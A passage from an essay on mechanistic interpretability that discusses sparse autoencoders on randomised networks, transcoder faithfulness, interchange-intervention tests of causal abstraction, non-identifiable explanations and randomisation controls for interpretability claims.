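In many settings, the scrambled networks scored about as well as the trained one, while the version with fresh noise stayed near chance. For the smallest model, the scrambled versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. So a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

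An autoencoder may find interpretable features in a random network because the network preserves sparse structure already in its input. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list recording which words or topics are present. A random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ turns it into $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but leaves $\mathbf{z}$ intact, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause. In other toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, and the paper leaves open which effect matters more.

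The features differed more between the scrambled and trained networks than the scores did. In the scrambled networks, latents tended to respond to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained networks, they became less tied to single words in later layers, and some responded to many different words that fitted one description. Heap and colleagues show that the usual average hides this difference, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

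A latent for "trainers" in a random network reflects something real, since the network does carry information about which word it received. Following Jacqueline Harding, however, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a pattern of activations as a representation of a property only if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information in its task. Copying the pattern in from another input must also be able to make the network mistake an input for one with the property. A random network easily meets the first condition, but it performs no task in which it could use the information.

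### Transcoders and replacement models

While a sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, a transcoder describes a step of the computation, because it predicts a layer's output from its input. It usually replaces an MLP, one of the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

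*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a "replacement model" in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. For a particular prompt, an attribution graph shows how the features affect one another and the output.

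The version of the replacement model for one prompt uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the MLPs' outputs. It fixes the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range, at the values they had in the original model. At each word and layer, an error node adds the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. If an MLP's output in some direction was 10 and the transcoder predicted 7, the error node adds 3.

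With these corrections, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features exist in the network. When the error nodes are large, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention is fixed.

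Testing the graph requires changing a feature and comparing the result with the original model. If a feature's value is halved, the error node still adds 3, because that gap was measured on the unchanged prompt. The gap might be quite different after the change, and the graph's prediction would then be wrong.

### A fitted part that the network doesn't have

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the move to transcoders added more risk than researchers, himself included, noticed at the time. An autoencoder's readable description of what activations contain is valid even if the network's computation is hard to follow in those terms. A transcoder is meant to show how the network gets from one set of activations to the next, but it could predict the next set correctly by a different method from the network's.

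He thinks the danger is limited because each transcoder replaces only one step, and two sorting programs that agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same program. To show that error is still possible within a single step, he chose a layer whose mechanism he knew exactly. It outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, which two simple units per number can compute: $|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

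Trained on random sparse inputs, the transcoder recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new feature that was active only for this input and produced the whole output for it. The layer itself has no such part and computes its output for the repeated input in the same way as for any other.

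A layer that should pass three non-negative numbers through unchanged is enough to show how such a transcoder goes wrong. Suppose the transcoder has one feature for each number, such as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ for the first, and a feature for the repeated input, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which adds its value to all three outputs.

| Input | The layer's output | The transcoder's output |
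|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the training data contain only the repeated input and inputs with at most one number above zero, the transcoder fits them perfectly. It also uses one active feature for the repeated input where the correct solution needs three, so the sparsity term rewards the wrong mechanism. Olah found that the memorised feature depended on the product of how often the input was repeated and how strongly the training rewarded sparsity.

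The third row of the table shows that a small change to the first number affects only the first output in the layer, but all three in the transcoder. The matrix of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the other features stayed slightly distorted.

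Olah presents this as preliminary and doesn't think a perfect match would be desirable in a real language model, where a feature may be spread over neurons that also serve other features, which blurs the Jacobian. We also can't tell from a toy example how often transcoders for real models make this error. But language data contain plenty of repeated text, so the conditions for the error are common.

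Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because a feature can write directly to a later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) used a small Boolean network whose true circuit was known. The transcoder turned multi-step circuits into sums of single-step ones, yet its explanations still matched the network's behaviour.

For example, suppose a network's first layer computes whether A and B are both on, and its second layer combines that result with C. A cross-layer feature could detect all three at once in the first layer and write the final answer directly to the second. The graph would then show a single step that doesn't use the result for A and B. Erasing that result would change the real network's output, but the graph would predict no change. This kind of error could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a language model reasons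 in stages.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

The best evidence for particular features comes from experiments that change them. Suppose an attribution graph shows that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. If the Texas feature does what the graph implies, replacing it with the California feature should change the answer to Sacramento. This prediction is risky because a model that had memorised the link between Dallas and Austin might not respond this way.

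Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts tools for studying features, the work included ten investigations, and the graphs, together with suitable prompts and interventions, uncovered a variety of new mechanisms. Anyone can now run such interventions on a model for which transcoders exist, using the software library *circuit-tracer* to set features to any value and see how the model's output changes.

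When an experimenter adds a feature's direction to a network's activations, she tests what the rest of the network does with that direction, but not how the network produced it. Olah's memorised feature would pass this test, because adding (1, 1, 1) to the layer's output has exactly the effect on later layers that the feature's description implies, even though no part of the layer detects the combination. To expose the error, she would have to change the layer's input, for instance by setting only two of the three numbers to 1.

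The California experiment would therefore give good evidence that later layers use a representation of the state. But a researcher would need further tests to show that the model gets from Dallas to Texas the way the transcoder's encoder implies.

### Working with the network's own neurons and weights

Some researchers trace circuits through the network's own neurons instead of fitted features. They have found small groups of neurons that carry out steps such as identifying the state a city is in, and changing those neurons alters the output. They still have to show that each group forms a part with a single job.

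Researchers can also decompose the weights, which determine what a network would do on any input, whereas activations show only what it does on the inputs someone has tried. They write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each of which is supposed to do one job. If these matrices add up exactly to the original weights, researchers don't need a replacement model or error nodes.

An exact sum still doesn't identify the parts, because every matrix is the sum of others in countless ways. Even the matrix that leaves two numbers unchanged has more than one natural split:

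$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first split has a separate piece for each of the two numbers, while the second has one piece for their average and another for their difference. Researchers need a further rule to choose between the splits, such as using as few pieces as possible for each input. That rule is an assumption about the network, much like sparsity in an autoencoder.

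Researchers can also train a network whose parts are easier to identify. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, then pruned them to find the circuit for a narrow task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. Pruning carries this risk because it keeps whatever is enough to perform the task, while the full network may rely on something that was removed. Even a faithful circuit in a specially trained network would not show how an ordinary network performs the same task.

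### Realists and instrumentalists about features

A realist thinks that a feature is a variable the network computes with, whether or not anyone has found it. An instrumentalist treats features as a convenient way to describe activations, to be judged by what researchers can do with them. Both can use the same autoencoder, but they should expect different results:

| If researchers... | A realist expects | An instrumentalist expects |
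|---|---|---|
| train autoencoders of several sizes | the same core features to recur | different lists that suit different tasks |
| randomise the network's weights | features that depend on learning to disappear | any regular pattern in the data to yield readable features |
| change a feature in unfamiliar cases | the effect to follow from the feature's role | the description to hold only near the data it was fitted to |
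| use a different method | the same features again | features shaped by each method's assumptions |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about features. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could detect them. They defend this view with Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, they argue, a network that predicts new cases extremely well has probably captured some real structure in the world. They also argue that a researcher's explanation is probably close to what the network does if it successfully predicts the network's activations at every layer and the activations count as representations under intervention.

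This argument is more convincing for some kinds of success than for others. High interpretability scores are weak evidence that the parts exist, since scrambled networks can get them too. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence, because Heap and colleagues often found similar reconstruction scores for trained and scrambled networks. Correct predictions about interventions are much harder to get by luck, and the second half of the argument sensibly requires them. But the argument doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further claim that the network's own explanation is unique, because two descriptions at different levels of detail could both be roughly true.

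Explanations of the same model can also contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research teams studied the same task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. Each explanation looked valid by the standards of the field. An instrumentalist could keep both if they were useful for different purposes, but a realist has to say that at least one is wrong and look for an experiment to decide between them.

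So far, the instrumentalist has the better account of an autoencoder's full list of latents. The list changes with the size of the dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Individual features that pass demanding tests favor the realist, since it would be odd if a merely convenient description predicted the effects of interventions in new cases. It makes sense to decide feature by feature, as biologists did with the details of the gating particles.

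For the blue square, that would mean testing how later layers use the activations. If they respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, the network treats colour as a separate variable, and the dictionary with six latents describes it better. If they respond only to particular combinations of colour and shape, the dictionary with nine latents describes it better. We can't settle this from the autoencoder's loss, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

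## What experiments on a network's internals can establish

To find out whether a network treats colour as a separate variable, researchers have to change its activations and see how the later layers respond. Mechanists want such experiments to show that a part of a simple model corresponds to a part of the network, but researchers disagree about whether any experiment can do this.

### Copying a value from one run into another

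Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out a widely used theory of these experiments in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It treats a network and a simple model as systems of causes and effects. The model is an abstraction of the network if there is a way to translate the network's states into the model's so that matching interventions have matching effects.

The usual test is the interchange intervention. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it, an experimenter takes the representation a network created for one input and swaps it in while the network processes another. The test has four steps:

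1. Choose a variable in the simple model and the part of the network that supposedly carries it.
2. Run the model and the network on a "source" input and record both values.
3. Run them on a "base" input, but overwrite the variable and the part with the recorded values.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the score, called interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of all pairs of inputs on which the outputs agree. In simplified notation:

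$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,N(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)) = A(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s))\,\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the simple model, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $Z$ is the variable in $A$, and $V$ is the matching part of $N$. A score of 1 means $A$ abstracts $N$ exactly, and a lower score means it does so approximately.

This test is harder to pass than a comparison of activations. The parity model of the two-out-of-three circuit passes that comparison for all eight inputs but can fail a swap. Copying the value of the gate for inputs 1 and 2 from a run on (1,1,0) into a run on (1,0,1) leaves two gates on, so the circuit outputs 1 but the parity model predicts 0.

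### Does the circuit keep a running total?

The adding model also fits the circuit perfectly. If someone offers it as the circuit's mechanism, they are claiming that the circuit totals inputs 1 and 2, stores the result and then adds input 3. We can test this with (0,0,1) as the base and (1,0,0) as the source:

| | Base (0,0,1) | Source (1,0,0) | Base, with the value copied from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
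| Running total in the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's output | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| AND gates that are on | none | none | none |
| Circuit's output | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The hypothesis predicts that copying the total will change the output to 1, because the copied total of 1 plus input 3, which is also 1, makes 2. But all three AND gates are off in both runs, so copying their values changes nothing, whichever gates are supposed to store the total. Copying inputs 1 and 2 themselves would change the output, but that is the same as running the circuit on (1,0,1), which doesn't show what happens inside it.

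A single failure refutes an exact claim, but researchers usually report an average over many pairs, which can be high even when the hypothesis is false. If we take the gate for inputs 1 and 2 as the running total, the circuit does what the hypothesis predicts in 54 of its 64 pairs of inputs, or 84%. The rate is this high because, when input 3 is off in the base, the output depends only on whether the total is 2, which is exactly what this gate records. All ten failures occur when input 3 is on in the base.

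The coarser variable "at least two inputs are on" does have a counterpart in the circuit: at least one gate is on. If we copy all three gates, the circuit always gives the output it gave for the source, as the hypothesis predicts, so the score is 64 out of 64. This is a weak success because everything that affects the output passes through those gates. Copying all of them would give the same result in any circuit that computed the right function.

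A more informative hypothesis is that the circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on, and separately checks whether input 3 is on together with either of them. If we place the first check at the gate for inputs 1 and 2, this hypothesis also passes all 64 tests. A circuit that stored the running total in a single register would fail, for instance on the two inputs in the table. The experiment supports a claim about part of the circuit because a plausible alternative circuit would have produced a different result.

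### A map that does the adding

In a neural network, a variable may be spread across many units, so researchers rarely copy whole units. They translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, copy one or more of those coordinates, and translate the result back. In distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues train this translation to make the network's outputs match the simple model's predictions. They allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

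Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, for swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At each layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
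- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The two-out-of-three circuit does not meet the condition about activations. The inputs (0,0,1) and (1,0,0) give different running totals but both leave every gate off, so no map, however complicated, could recover the running total from the gates.

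But a trivial change to the circuit removes this protection. Suppose we add three wires that carry the inputs past the AND gates and connect to nothing. These wires don't affect the output, but each combination of inputs now produces a different pattern across the gates and wires. We can therefore choose a reversible map from each pattern to a running total, the value of input 3 and a remainder.

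If we copy a total of 1 into the run on (0,0,1), the new combination is a total of 1 with input 3 on. The map can translate this back into the pattern for (0,1,1), which turns on the gate for inputs 2 and 3. That gate was off in both runs, and turning it on makes the circuit output 1, as predicted. Some combinations don't arise from any input, but enough unused patterns have the right outputs to cover them. The running total now passes all 64 tests even though the circuit still doesn't add, because the map does the adding.

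Real networks may resemble the circuit with the extra wires. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with randomly initialised weights almost certainly meet the condition about activations. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had already described a related "interpretability illusion", in which a swap changes a network's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that the resulting explanation can still be useful for prediction and control. That may satisfy a pragmatist, but it won't satisfy a mechanist if the network doesn't ordinarily use the pathway.

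### How easily researchers can find such maps

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that checks each pair for equality scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones when the maps were linear, but the difference disappeared with flexible maps. From the linear maps alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the network stored the equalities only in its early layers. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

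A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even before training. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to that score only once the model was fully trained.

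The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. The evidence about them comes from experiments on a few small systems. Training also did not always find a map. One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first vector and does the rest in a single step, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

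They also found that some of these maps scored poorly when trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with different names. Other held-out examples had not revealed this problem, so a researcher should choose test cases that differ systematically from the training cases.

Requiring maps to be linear also blocks most of these empty successes, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly, despite evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. A linear map could therefore fail either because the variable is absent or because the map is too simple to find it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy and advise researchers to decide case by case.

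### Many explanations that pass

Several explanations may pass even when each variable must be represented by whole units. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. On average, they could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could carry the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

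These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Of the 56 formulas Méloux and colleagues tried on a second XOR network, four passed. Two of the four are "at least one input is on, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are on or neither is". These two formulas use the same units and differ only in which state of a unit counts as "on", so most people would call them one mechanism in two notations. Many of the gate interpretations differ just as little. One unit could be read as either "the first or second unit below is on" or "the first unit below is on", because the second is never on without the first. An experimenter could try to separate these readings by forcing the second unit on while the first is off.

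Other disagreements about the same network are real. The variable "at least one input is on" could be assigned to either of two units in the first layer, and both assignments passed every test. An engineer could not use these tests to determine which unit to repair.

The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

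In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search that was feasible only in the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits. In the small networks, preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. These results do not show how many explanations a large language model would allow.

### Queries, admissible forms and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general account of these failures. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

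The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate in the wide sense, with three choices behind it. Someone has to choose the queries $q$ that the explanation should answer and how much each one counts, which together form a distribution $\mu$. They also choose the set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations and a measure $D$ of the error in an answer. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest expected error:

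$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. Methods that look very different turn out to be versions of this formula:

| Kind of explanation | Queries | Admissible forms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree fitted to a classifier | What is the output for this input? | Trees up to a chosen size | Share of outputs that differ |
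| Probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Simple classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit | What is the output if everything outside the circuit is switched off? | Parts of the network | Difference between the output probabilities |
| Causal abstraction | What is the output after this swap? | Ways of matching variables to parts | Share of outputs that differ |

The quantity $1 - L_\mu$ is the fidelity score for the tree and the interchange intervention accuracy for causal abstraction. The researcher chooses the queries and forms, but once she has chosen them, which explanation fits best is a matter of fact. Researchers can still choose queries that favour their preferred explanation, but the paper recommends that they report the choice so that readers can take it into account.

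Several explanations can fit the evidence equally well for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where too many admissible models fit the query results, as when several decision trees match the same outputs. This mainly affects methods that only predict, and the usual remedy is to admit fewer kinds of model. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects experiments that switch parts off, and the remedy is to run further, more targeted interventions.

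The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network that copies its input $X$ into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is on. Suppose a researcher tests each candidate circuit by switching off everything outside it. The output still equals $X$ with only $A$ left, with only $B$ left, or with both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and since the two units play identical roles, no general preference for simplicity could break it.

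Interchange interventions can rule out both single-unit circuits. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to the value it has when $X$ is 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only $B$ predicts 0 because it leaves out $A$. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, so the researcher correctly concludes that both units matter. She knew where to intervene because she could see the whole network. In a large network, backup pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

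### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

A researcher can check for dead-salmon results by applying the same method to a network of the same design with random weights. If the method finds an equally good explanation there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned. Sparse autoencoders, for example, have found features that looked interpretable in language models with randomized weights.

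*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to $B$ randomised networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

A small $\hat p$ means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Twenty random networks are enough to bring $\hat p$ just below 0.05, the conventional significance threshold, if none of them does as well.

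The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. In an experiment with BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much better than guessing would. But the test could not distinguish these probes from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies. The input words already carry much of this information, and random layers preserve enough of it for a probe to find.

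A control with randomised layers can also support a claim about what a model has learned. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the final layers, probes on the trained model did significantly better than probes on the randomised ones, which suggests that the trained model had learned something about geography beyond what was in the word vectors.

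The same comparison counts against the flexible maps in the experiment with Juana and Kristi, because those maps scored as well on an untrained model as on a trained one. But doing better on a trained network than on random ones is only a first test of an explanation. It helps to show that the result depends on training, but two incompatible explanations could both pass.

Interventions can also refute a popular explanation. The revised version of the paper cites 2026 work on models that reason in internal activations instead of written text. Researchers had proposed explanations of how these "latent thoughts" shape the models' answers, but later studies found that the thoughts often didn't cause the answers.

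### Do mechanistic models just answer more questions?

If every explanation is a surrogate for some set of queries, then phenomenological and mechanistic models differ in which queries we can answer with them. We can use the adding model to answer questions about the two-out-of-three circuit's inputs, and a diagram of the gates to answer questions about both its inputs and its parts. On this view, a surrogate's maker can settle most arguments about whether it "really" explains by stating which questions it is for.

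A mechanist can accept much of this and still object that the questions about gates are special. Adding them to the list already requires the model to represent the circuit's parts, which is Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement.

The objection holds even for a model that does not resemble a mechanism. Someone could run the circuit on all eight inputs with each AND gate left alone, forced to 0 or forced to 1, and list the 216 results. This table would give the result for every combination of forced gates, but only because it has a column for each gate. It would describe the mechanism clumsily, but the mechanist would have no reason to call it phenomenological.

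The mechanist can also say that correct answers are evidence that a model's parts exist, but not what it means for them to exist. Craver, for example, also requires a real part to exist in the ordinary conditions the explanation covers. The map that places a running total in the circuit with extra wires passes every swap but fails this condition, because it depends on a gate that was off in both runs it was supposed to explain.

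*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view of explanation but does not require mechanists to give up realism. It points out that a realist looking for the one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters to her as much as to anyone. This seems right, and it also suggests when she can stop looking. If two models predict the same result for every possible intervention on every part, as the two XOR formulas appear to, she can treat them as two notations for the same mechanism. Otherwise, some experiment could decide between them, although it may be very hard to find in a large network.
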